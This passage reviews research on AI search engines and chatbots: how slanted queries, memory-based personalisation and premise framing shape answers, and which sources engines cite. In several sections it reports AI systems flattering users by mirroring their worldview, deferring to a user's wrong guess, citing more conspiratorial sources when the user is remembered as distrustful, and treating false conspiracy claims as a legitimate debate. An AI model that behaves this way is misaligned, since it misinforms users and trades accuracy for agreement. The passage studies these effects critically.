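Sharma and colleagues suggest several reasons why the tools differed. People wrote longer, more expressive messages to the chatbot. One participant complained that American college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking whether that was the real issue. Typing to a chatbot also resembles talking to a person, and people often give opinions in conversation. Speakers tend to adopt each other's way of speaking, so users may use similar language when a chatbot argues for one side.

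These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test any of them separately. Part of the gap may come from how openly people showed a leaning. A search for "sanctuary city funding" looks neutral to a coder, even if the person plans to open only the articles in favour. The search engine may also have encouraged short queries. It matched words by how they sound, while the chatbot matched passages by meaning, so a long question would probably have worked badly in the search engine. Google handles full sentences, so the gap between a chatbot and a good search engine could be smaller.

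One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and then asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. The participant seems to have been accepting an offer from the chatbot. If so, some confirmatory queries began as the chatbot's suggestions, and a designer could reduce them by having it offer arguments on both sides.

Evidence from an unrelated subject, live events, suggests that the empty chat box itself narrows people's searches. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend from a catalogue of about 4,000. One in 20 would receive either a ticket or cash, which gave them a reason to search properly. People with a menu of filters looked at an average of 1.87 of the catalogue's three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.10 for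 people with only a chat box. The chat-only group also asked more often for things the catalogue did not contain, such as "food related events".

Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber, although no opinions were involved. They argue that a menu shows people what there is to look for, while an empty text box leaves them to rely on what they already have in mind. People with no particular event in mind valued their choice at $15.89 less with chat than with filters, while people who wanted a specific artist or team did equally well with either. The same could apply to opinions. Someone who has never heard the main argument against debt relief cannot ask about it by name, but might see it in a headline in a list of links.

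The event study also addresses the worry that findings from a 2023 model are out of date. The researchers used three models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4, to write the chat replies and found no significant differences between them in how people valued their choice, how long they searched or how satisfied they were. But all three received the same retrieved events, so a newer model that also planned the searches might do better.

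Users state their opinions less often in real conversations than laboratory conversations might suggest. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Users stated their own position in 8.2% and 10.6% of the political conversations in two collections, and in 27.8% of those in the third, which consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly. Across all three, users asked for information or an explanation in about 65% of political messages, and expressed an opinion or argued in 9%.

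This makes the complaint about greedy colleges look unusual. Slanted questions may still be common, though, because people can seek confirmation without stating an opinion. For example, a request for the benefits of funding sanctuary cities would count as a request for information in Zu's data. Participants in the experiment had also just rated their position and written down their first thoughts on a topic chosen because people disagree about it, which probably brought out more opinion than a normal search would. News can have a similar effect. American users took sides more often just after the result of the 2024 presidential election.

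### The narrow search effect

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how slanted queries lead to slanted results, a step that the neutral chatbot had largely removed. In what they call the "narrow search effect", people choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, the search tool returns whatever matches those terms most closely, and beliefs then change less than they would after a broader search. Even when a tool would show two people the same page for the same query, they can still see different results because they rarely type the same query.

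The effect shows up in national search data. Between the 2020 presidential election and the inauguration, people in states with a higher Republican vote were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for the same phrases about Biden. The correlation was 0.53 across the states and Washington, DC.

The paper reports 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly on less partisan subjects. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, petrol prices and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. Their beliefs weakly predicted which way their terms leaned, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Only 9% to 34% of terms leaned either way, depending on the topic. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had been trying to confirm what they believed.

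Search terms that leaned to one side had a larger effect. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed on all six topics, by between 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. Random assignment rules out earlier beliefs as the cause. In a separate check, 251 people thought they were seeing results for different caffeine searches, but all saw the same balanced page. Their beliefs did not differ, so the earlier differences came from the content of the results rather than the wording of the search alone.

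A slanted search can affect what people do next. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

Chatbot answers had similar effects. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to the same opposite queries. The answers usually mentioned the other side. For example, a list of caffeine's benefits ended with a warning that too much causes insomnia. Beliefs still moved in the direction of the query, so these caveats were evidently not enough to balance the answers.

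The best estimate of the size of this effect comes from an experiment that tracked people's beliefs about caffeine, their search terms and their beliefs after searching. Half of the 751 participants searched Google in their own words, and the other half had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones in both groups, with a coefficient of 0.64 for people who used their own words and 0.55 for the rest. (A coefficient of 1 would mean that a one-point difference before the search remained a one-point difference after it.) The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small. Among people who used their own words, the direction of the search term accounted for about 7% of the link between earlier and later beliefs. People mostly kept their views for other reasons, some of them sensible, since one page of search results should seldom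 outweigh years of drinking coffee without trouble.

The narrow search effect is large for someone who types a slanted query but modest on average, because most queries are not very slanted.

### Engines that write their own searches

In the GPT-4 experiment, the chatbot retrieved documents for whatever the person had typed. Current engines usually write their own search queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek use different and complex strategies to do this. An engine could correct a slanted question by also searching for the other side, or repeat the slant in every search.

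Leung and Urminsky found that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy, but did not do this consistently. When they repeated the caffeine experiment on Bing, the narrow search effect appeared again.

A wrong guess included with a question can also mislead newer models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave AI agents a question along with a wrong guess at the answer, and let them search a test collection with equal sets of sources for the wrong and right answers. The effect varied widely between models. In the worst case, the guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. The models went wrong at different stages. Some versions of GPT-5.6 retrieved fewer sources that contradicted the guess. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next still found most of these sources but opened far fewer of them.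 Other models went wrong after opening them.

These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary search. The two sets of sources used different vocabulary, so an agent that repeated the words of the guess would find pages supporting it. On the real web, good pages on both sides of an argument share many words. The test also cannot show whether the models favoured the guess itself or deferred to the user who made it. Either way, a person who includes a hunch in a question cannot count on the engine to look for other answers.

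### Chatbots compared with search engines

In the GPT-4 experiment, people asked more slanted questions with a chatbot than with a search engine. The evidence is mixed on whether chatbot users also end up with a narrower picture. In the narrow search studies, opposite queries about petrol prices moved beliefs by about the same amount on ChatGPT as on Google. ChatGPT had the larger effect for crime rates (0.53 standard deviations against 0.29), and Google had the larger effect for nuclear energy (1.39 against 0.50). These were separate experiments at different times, so small differences mean little, but the results show no general disadvantage for chatbots.

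Tests of political knowledge have also found little difference between chatbots and search engines. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran trials in which people in the UK researched political issues with one or the other. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount with both, even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, compared ChatGPT with Google on US crime rates and vaccine safety, and found no substantive difference in how much people learned or how confident they felt.

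These results are evidence against the idea that chatbots leave people misinformed. They are weaker evidence about echo chambers, because someone can learn ten true facts that all support the same side. A test for narrowing would have to ask people for the best arguments against their own view, before and after the search, and compare the tools by how those answers changed. The essays in the GPT-4 experiment came closest to such a test, and they showed no difference.

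No one seems to have directly repeated that experiment with a current chatbot and a real search engine. The claim that chat makes people's questions more slanted therefore rests on one study of 115 people, which won a best-paper award at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Much more evidence supports the wider claim that people's wording reflects their beliefs and affects what they find.

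### Broader questions and broader results

Few people mean to search narrowly, so pointing out the problem might help. Leung and Urminsky tried two remedies of this kind. In one, they asked people to search about caffeine a second time, hoping they would notice the slant and correct it. People's final beliefs followed their earlier beliefs as closely as after a single search, but with only 130 people, the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

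The other remedy worked better. Before some participants searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, the researchers asked them to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. The two groups ended 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale without this prompt and 0.87 points apart with it. That cut the gap by almost half, though Scientific American reported that pointing out the bias had "only a small effect". The drawback is that people would have to stop and do this before every search.

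A visible menu requires less of users. In the event study, people looked at 1.10 categories with chat alone, and putting the filters beside the chat box brought that number back up to 1.62. The equivalent for a disputed question might be a short list of the main positions, shown before or beside the answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest something similar, a chatbot that proposes different questions to try, but they did not build one.

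Search tools can also broaden the results without asking the user to do anything. Leung and Urminsky tested this in four experiments with their own search engine and chatbot:

- 333 people searched about caffeine, and some unknowingly received results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" in place of their own search term.
- 770 people searched about age and thinking ability, and half received a mix of positive and negative results.
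- 193 people searched about caffeine, and half received a list that alternated between their own results and broader ones.
- 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability. One version had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with pros and cons.

In all four, people who received broader material ended with different beliefs on average from those who received the usual material. In the chatbot experiment, people who used the balanced version ended with a more positive view of how mental ability changes with age, by about 0.6 points. People rated the broader results and answers as no less useful or relevant than the usual ones. For chatbots, the change takes only a line in the instructions.

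The experiments do not quite show that broader results bring people's views closer together, though. They compare average beliefs, which moved towards a more favourable view of caffeine and of ageing. That shift could mean that people became better informed, or that everyone became too optimistic. The experiment in which 751 people searched about caffeine is better evidence, because it measured beliefs beforehand and found that they had slightly less influence on what people believed after a broad search.

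Balanced results can also do harm when one side is wrong. Leung and Urminsky give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, where broader results could expose some people to a falsehood they had not been looking for. In *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung told Biz New Orleans that the team still had to work out when broadening "could inadvertently increase exposure to inaccurate content". A search engine would need to tell a real dispute from a settled question. The evidence for broadening also comes largely from topics on which people are willing to change their minds. For that reason, the researchers kept President Biden's name out of the question about age and thinking ability, although the debate about his fitness for office had inspired it.

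In a small survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. The button would not force balanced results on people who want a specific fact, but it would only help users who noticed that their search was narrow. The people who wrote slanted search terms about their own food and drink mostly thought they were just looking for information.

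## Answers that lean towards the question or the user

Slanted questions often produced slanted answers in Venkit and colleagues' tests of commercial engines, though Sharma and colleagues' neutral chatbot showed that they don't have to. An answer can become slanted in two ways. The engine can retrieve passages that agree with the wording of a query, and the model then writes as if the query's premise were true. Everyone who types those words is exposed to the same slant. An engine can also use what it has stored about a person, so two people who type the same words get different answers. There is much more evidence for the effect of wording.

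### How wording selects the evidence

A search for "Why should zoos exist?" favours pages that give reasons for zoos, such as breeding programmes for endangered species, while a search for "Why should zoos not exist?" favours pages about cramped enclosures and distressed animals. The engine then picks the passages closest to the question, so an article that covers both sides may contribute only the paragraphs that support the question's side. Since the question begins with "why", the model will probably write a list of reasons. Every sentence in both answers could be true and correctly cited, yet someone who read only one might not learn that people disagree.

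Even simple retrieval software shows the first part of this effect. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested six retrievers, programs that rank documents by how well they match a query. Five convert the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then rank documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. The sixth, an older method called BM25, looks for words that the query and document share.

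The retrievers searched about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each pair about the same story and the same aspect of it. In one pair about a proposed minimum wage of $10.10, the left-leaning question mentioned people escaping poverty and the right-leaning one mentioned lost jobs. The researchers scored the top ten results for each question:

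lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ 10

If four of the ten articles lean right and two lean left, the score is 0.2. All six retrievers returned results that leaned further right for right-leaning questions than for left-leaning ones. The gap was about twice as large for BM25 and OpenAI's retriever as for the other four. All six also favoured the asker's side on 2,552 real questions from two political forums on Reddit.

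Some of this is what a retriever is meant to do, since an article about lost jobs is a good match for a question about lost jobs. But most of the gap remained when Tang and colleagues adjusted for differences in vocabulary, so shared words were not the main cause. Wording can also reflect a user's dialect as well as their politics, and on health questions every retriever was worse at finding the right answer when the question was in African American Language than when it was in White Mainstream English.

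Live answer engines are similarly sensitive to wording. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, asked Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was dangerous, and then why it was safe. They measured overlap by dividing the number of pages cited in both answers by the number cited in either. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited seven pages, an overlap of 0.16 would mean they shared about two. Even when both answers cited the same page, they drew on very different parts of it.

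Chance accounts for some of the difference, because AI Overviews can cite different pages when someone repeats a search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that overviews' sources varied more between repeated searches than ordinary Google results did. But an overview's sources and the ordinary results for the same query had an average overlap of only 0.18, far less than the overlap between two runs of the same engine. Changing "safe" to "dangerous" therefore seems to have changed an overview's sources about as much as switching to a different search tool. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different queries and Grossman and colleagues collected their data in December 2025, after the medical study came out.

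### When the model accepts the premise

A question can contain an assumption without expressing an opinion. Wong and colleagues also searched for 13 diagnoses whose existence or definition doctors dispute. Both engines always mentioned the dispute when the search was only the condition's name, but just 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when the search asked for its symptoms. Some answers listed the symptoms and left out the controversy even though their sources discussed it. People who have just been told they have such a condition are quite likely to search for its symptoms, and they have good reason to want to know about the dispute.

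*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how a question's wording affects the written answer with the evidence held fixed. Eight models received the same summaries of clinical trials and answered matched questions, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does not work. A model judge recorded whether each answer said the treatment made the outcome higher, lower or no different, or left it uncertain. Answers to oppositely worded questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positively worded question, so most of the disagreement was not due to the wording. Wording had a larger effect in longer conversations where the user kept pressing the point.

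The small gap suggests that much of the slant in live engines comes from the choice of sources. Clinical trials may be a favourable case, though, because they often support a clear conclusion, unlike arguments about zoos. The judge also recorded only the overall conclusion, so two answers could agree that a treatment works while one focused on its benefits and the other on its side effects.

Other experiments disagree about how much wording and slanted searches matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that health questions containing a false assumption often misled models even when they had helpful documents. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), slanting the search step of an automated fact-checker changed about half of the retrieved documents but changed the verdicts only modestly. That stability may not carry over to answer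 engines, because their answers can vary more in what they mention than a verdict on a specific claim can.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model can go along with a question. Sycophancy is putting the user's approval ahead of accuracy. In a framing effect, the model reasons from an assumption in the question, without social pressure. Training a model to be less sycophantic might therefore do little for someone who asks about the symptoms of a disputed condition, because the question assumes the condition exists.

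In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers also told models to search for evidence against their leading answer. This raised accuracy by 23 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and 30 points for Z.AI's GLM-5, but lowered it by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened contrary evidence more often. Developers would need to test such an instruction on each model before relying on it.

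Retrieved text can also lead a model to disagree with the user. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. Search should therefore reduce sycophancy if it finds such a source, which is less likely when the query already favours the user's side. Slanted evidence does not always change a model's answer, though. *MillStone* (2025) asked neutrally worded questions and supplied arguments, and on some issues a model kept its initial position even when the arguments were one-sided. This resistance helps if the initial position is sound, but it could also give all users the same slant.

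Over a long conversation, an answer engine may lean one way and then the other. In *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025) asked three models with web search 15 probing questions on each of 1,180 topics. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its stance about twice per conversation, Llama 4 Maverick five times and GPT-4o-mini nine times. The researchers call this severe, but their test counts any answer that criticises the topic as a critical stance, and a question about drawbacks more or less requires criticism. They also did not run the conversations without search, so the results do not show whether search made the models less stable. All three models are now old.

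### Conspiracy theories in AI Overviews

Questions based on a conspiracy theory are a harder test, because agreeing with the user means repeating a falsehood. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026) describes how Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, of the Australian research centre ADM+S, studied the way AI Overviews handle two such theories. One theory is that the trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails" from large programmes to modify the weather or climate. The other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning model, are an elite plot to monitor and control residents.

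The researchers took ideas for queries from public forums and Google Trends. Some queries used neutral terms, such as "15-minute cities", while others hinted at belief, such as "15 minute city segregation". For a week in January 2026, the team collected the first page of Google results for each query. They compared the overviews, the sources these linked to and the ordinary lists of results. They judged the overviews on whether they debunked the theory, how thoroughly they did so, and whether they presented false claims as a legitimate position.

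Conspiratorial wording produced notably different overviews, but on both topics they generally debunked the theory. The debunking was often cursory, sometimes only calling the theory misinformation. Chemtrails came up very rarely as a conspiracy theory in the overviews. The results for 15-minute cities were worse, with 12.5% of overviews presenting the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For example, the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" produced an overview that described critics' focus on control as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". In their account, the researchers do not say how many overviews the 12.5% is based on, so it is hard to know how precise the figure is.

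The age of the theories may explain the difference. The chemtrail theory dates from the 1990s, and Google moved problematic results lower down after researchers criticised the company over the theory in 2015. Conspiracy theories about 15-minute cities are newer, and Google may have done less about them.

Kasianenko had presented earlier results on chemtrails at a conference in November 2025, and her colleague Axel Bruns summarised them on his blog. According to his post, *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025), the ordinary lists of results were grouped by theme and depended little on whether a query supported the theory. The overviews usually contained no explicit challenge to the theory, a less favourable finding than the later one. A search for "fake clouds" could bring up a general overview of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.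 Such an overview might encourage belief in chemtrails without containing any false statements, by implying that "fake clouds" refers to real research.

In response to the 2026 findings, Google said that overviews, like ordinary search, aim to "match content from the web to the words in your query", and that the vast majority are accurate. Matching the user's words also partly explains why slanted queries bring up slanted evidence.

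*Just Asking Questions* (2025) found that chatbots responded differently to questions about conspiracy theories. Perplexity described the theories' claims and was the most consistent at countering them with facts. Gemini 1.5 Flash often declined to engage, which could send a dissatisfied user to a less careful chatbot.

On other sensitive topics, Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of overviews took a stance, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with search. Google builds overviews with a similar Gemini model, so the difference probably comes more from how the company set up the product than from what the model can do. The figures do not measure how often the stance matched the slant of the question, and taking a stance is right when the evidence is clear.

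### Answers that depend on who is asking

The slant discussed so far comes from the wording of the query. Eli Pariser's filter bubble thesis was instead about the user, and held that search engines and social networks learn what each person likes and quietly filter out the rest.

Ordinary search was less personalised than predicted. Robertson and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) recorded which results Google showed American volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections, and which links the volunteers followed. Party loyalty had only a small and inconsistent relationship with how much partisan news appeared in people's results, and was more closely related to which results they chose to follow. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) also reports that earlier audits of search engines found relatively limited personalisation.

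Answer engines have more personal information to work with than traditional search engines. ChatGPT can remember past conversations and follow a user's custom instructions. Google said in May 2025 that AI Mode would tailor suggestions to a person's past searches and, with their permission, to their Gmail. Past searches show which topics interest someone, but a conversation may also reveal their politics, their health problems and their opinion of the news.

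*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) cites evidence that when memory systems compress what a user said, they can keep a misconception and drop the context that clarified it. A system might record that a user believes a rumour when the user only asked whether it was true.

Hagar ran the most detailed of these memory tests. In October 2026, he asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the US midterm elections, including whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. For each model and question, he changed only a remembered sentence about the user. He ran every combination ten times, producing 3,000 answers.

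Hagar looked mainly at the first three articles that each answer cited. To measure partisan balance, he subtracted the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and divided the result by the number of articles cited, counting at most three. An answer that cited two right-leaning articles and one left-leaning one would score (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

| What the model remembered | Measure | Change from no memory |
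|---|---|---|
| User likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points |
| User likes a named centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points |
| User likes a named right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points |
| User is a Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 |
| User is a Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 (not significant) |
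| User distrusts mainstream media | Partisan balance | +0.123 |
| User distrusts mainstream media | False or conspiratorial article cited anywhere | +6.3 points |

A preference for a publisher had by far the clearest effect. When the memory included a preference for a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Luna cited that publisher among its first three sources in 58% of answers, up from 8%. Users may want this, but someone who once praised a newspaper's sports pages has not asked for its political coverage.

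The effect of party was smaller, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. Without any memory, all six models leaned left, by between 0.10 and 0.36, which implies that the sources shown to a user remembered as a Republican were on average closer to an even balance than before and still did not lean right. A memory that the user was a professor or an estate agent had no significant effect, so the models did not appear to infer politics from a job. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect either, which suggests that the content of the memories mattered and not just their presence.

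The increase in false or conspiratorial sources came mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 24% of answers without a memory and 54% with the memory about distrust. The three OpenAI models never cited them. The memory about distrust also included the user's developing theory about problems with the integrity of the election, so the result does not show the effect of distrust alone. An answer may also cite a false article to rebut it.

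Hagar built his own test system and did not audit ChatGPT or Claude as products. He placed the single memory directly before the question, where it may have had more influence than it would among dozens of others. But the search results were fixed, so the memory could not change which pages the engine found. A real product might add a remembered preference to its search queries, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would change the articles it retrieved.

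Auditing a commercial product is harder. Auditors usually create accounts that differ in only one respect and compare their results. They also compare identical accounts to measure how much results vary by chance. AI Overviews vary more between runs than ordinary search results do, so auditing them takes more repetitions. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) used a version of this method on ten AI assistants built into web browsers. The researchers revealed an interest in horses, then checked whether the assistant suggested riding when asked for holiday activities. This test can detect personalisation, but it does not show whether an assistant hides opposing political views. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) includes a survey that asked people to copy out what ChatGPT had stored about them. Researchers could use such records to build realistic test accounts.

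There is therefore little direct evidence of a personalised filter bubble in AI search. Hagar's experiment shows that memory can change an answer's sources, but none of these studies compares the political answers that real users with different histories get from AI Mode or ChatGPT. A slant can also be hard to detect by counting sources, because two users could receive the same citations with very different framing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" for answers that excessively mirror a user's worldview, which can happen without open agreement.

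### When a summary broadens the view

A written answer can also show people views they would not have chosen to read. In the *Nature* study, partisan differences were clearer in the links people followed than in the results Google showed. An answer engine takes away some of people's choice over what to read. Someone who supports zoos might skip a headline about animal suffering, but would probably read a sentence about it in the middle of an answer.

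The Australian study offers some support for this. Conspiratorial searches brought up YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, but the overview above them generally said the theory was false. Someone who would have gone straight to a video could see at least a brief rebuttal first. Wong and colleagues found something similar for disputed diagnoses. Both engines always mentioned the dispute when the query was just the condition's name.

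How a model uses its sources affects whether its answer broadens the user's view. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) gave models one article from each side of a political story, so retrieval could not favour either one. The answers could still amplify selective framing, because a model has to leave out most of the facts when it condenses the articles.

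## Which sources an answer uses and which it leaves out

An AI search engine can leave out the same sources for every user. If it rarely retrieves forum threads, everyone who asks about a weedkiller misses the accounts of gardeners who have tried the product. Researchers look for these answer bubbles by comparing engines with each other and with ordinary search.

Huang and colleagues put each of their 11,000 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini twice, once without web access and once with a search tool, and to Perplexity's search service, with a Grok 4.1 model writing the answers. They also collected Google's ordinary results for each query, and the AI Overview if there was one.

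### How far the sources differ

For each system, the researchers listed the 100 websites it cited most often, then calculated the overlap between two lists as a share of all the sites on either list. AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results overlapped by 68%. GPT-4o-mini overlapped by only 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with the ordinary results, and Perplexity by 35% and 38% respectively. The low percentages can make the lists look more different than they are, since two lists of 100 with an overlap of 24% still share about 39 sites.

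The types of site also differed:

| | GPT-4o-mini with search | Perplexity | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations per query | 3.2 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Queries with a Wikipedia link | 49% | 58% | 28% | 81% |
| Share of citations: encyclopedias and reference | 27.3% | 13.1% | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| Share of citations: news | 7.2% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Share of citations: government and institutions | 7.0% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
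| Share of citations: social media and forums | 0.1% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity cited almost no social media or forums. This makes no difference to someone checking a date, but someone who wants to know how a product holds up after two years of use would miss many first-hand accounts.

Wikipedia was the most cited site on every system. Google's ordinary results included it most often, but as one of nine or ten links, while GPT-4o-mini typically cited three pages. The 28% figure for AI Overviews seems to count queries that produced no overview. When an overview did appear, it cited Wikipedia about half the time. The choice of queries probably raises all these figures, because Google built the Natural Questions collection from searches with a Wikipedia page near the top of the results.

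Two systems can favour the same websites and still cite different pages for a given question. Grossman and colleagues found that the pages in overviews overlapped even less with those in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers (0.11) than with those in ordinary results (0.18), although the models behind the overviews and Gemini's answers are similar.

Differences like these existed before answer engines. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's for 100 queries, using a measure that gives more weight to links near the top. The similarity was 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google's ordinary results and its overviews. Switching from Google to Bing therefore already changed what people saw, but few people used Bing. Overviews appear in the search engine that most people already use.

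### Which websites lose out

Some sites are missing because their owners have told Google not to use their pages to train Gemini or as sources for its answers. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, *The New York Times* and *Nature*, although Google's ordinary results and overviews both did. All 21 had blocked Gemini in this way. A reader could easily assume that they had published nothing useful on the subject.

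The block does not apply to AI Overviews, but they also cited sites with the block less often than ordinary search did, for unknown reasons. Both AI Overviews and Gemini cited fewer government and educational institutions than ordinary search did, and more pages from Google's own sites, particularly YouTube.

Studies disagree about whether answer engines favour large websites or obscure ones. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the first source listed was one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, which used 4,706 queries in September 2025, also found that ordinary search linked to popular sites more often. About 89% of the sites in its ordinary results were among the million most visited, compared with 81% to 86% for the five generative systems.

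*The Rise of AI Search* found the reverse, with overviews linking more often to the top 1,000 sites and less often to smaller ones. It covered far more countries and used a different popularity ranking, based on how often devices look up a site's address. But in its supplement, 23.3% of the sites in overviews fell outside the top million, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results. The main comparison averages over queries, which may explain the discrepancy, but the evidence for a shift towards large sites is weaker than the evidence against it.

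The proposed remedies are also in tension. *The Rise of AI Search* recommends that companies set diversity quotas for reliable sources, so that engines rely less on the same few sites. Grossman and colleagues want engines to use more popular and reputable sources, because many small ones are unvetted. They also suggest that the companies pay for independent reviews of niche websites, which could make the two aims compatible. Neither paper tested its proposals.

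### Whether the sources are more or less credible

*The Rise of AI Search* found that overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary results do, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite. Both teams relied on ratings of whole websites, but they used different ratings and comparisons, which partly explains the disagreement.

Xu and colleagues used PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Links in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page of the same searches.

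*The Rise of AI Search* took its ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts media sites into high, medium and low credibility. The paper merged the medium and low groups as "low credibility", so the label covers sites that are merely inconsistent as well as those that promote conspiracy theories. Overviews had a smaller share of highly rated sites than ordinary results did, a smaller share of left-leaning sites, and a larger share of centrist and right-leaning ones.

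Xu and colleagues argue that such broad categories hide real differences between sites. They are right, but this probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because when they repeated their comparison using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual accuracy, overviews still scored higher. Overviews scored only slightly higher on a third set of ratings, and there was no significant difference on a fourth, which estimates a site's reliability from the links between news sites.

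What counts as an ordinary result seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, which comes to about 32 per search, and half of these led to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. *The Rise of AI Search* counted only the traditional results that come with a snippet of text. It collected them through a data service that gave Huang and colleagues about nine or ten results per query. Xu and colleagues also tried counting fewer links, and the advantage of overviews shrank and then reversed:

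| First-page links counted | Average PC1, ordinary results | Average PC1, overview |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| All | 0.618 | 0.728 |

On average, someone who opens only the top result is therefore slightly better off than someone who relies on the overview's sources. Overviews have an advantage mainly because they leave out the social media links further down the page.

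The query samples also differ. Xu and colleagues used searches trending in the United States in spring 2026, while *The Rise of AI Search* used about 11,400 queries from older collections and ran them in up to 243 countries in late 2024 and 2025. Google may have changed how it chooses sources between the two studies.

Many sites had no rating. PC1 covered 60% of the links in overviews and 49% of those on the first page, and the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings covered only about a fifth of the sites in *The Rise of AI Search*. Unrated sites are not necessarily bad. For example, the American football league's site, nfl.com, has no PC1 score but is a good source for game start times. Facebook has a single rating, so a hospital's official page gets the same score as a stranger's post about a miracle cure.

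Grossman and colleagues made a third comparison, using questions about what individual American politicians are known for. Media Bias/Fact Check gave medium or low ratings to 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews, 15.0% of those in Gemini's answers and 10.6% of those in ordinary results. The difference between overviews and ordinary results is 0.8 percentage points. None of this supports a strong claim that overviews use worse sources than ordinary results, or much better ones.

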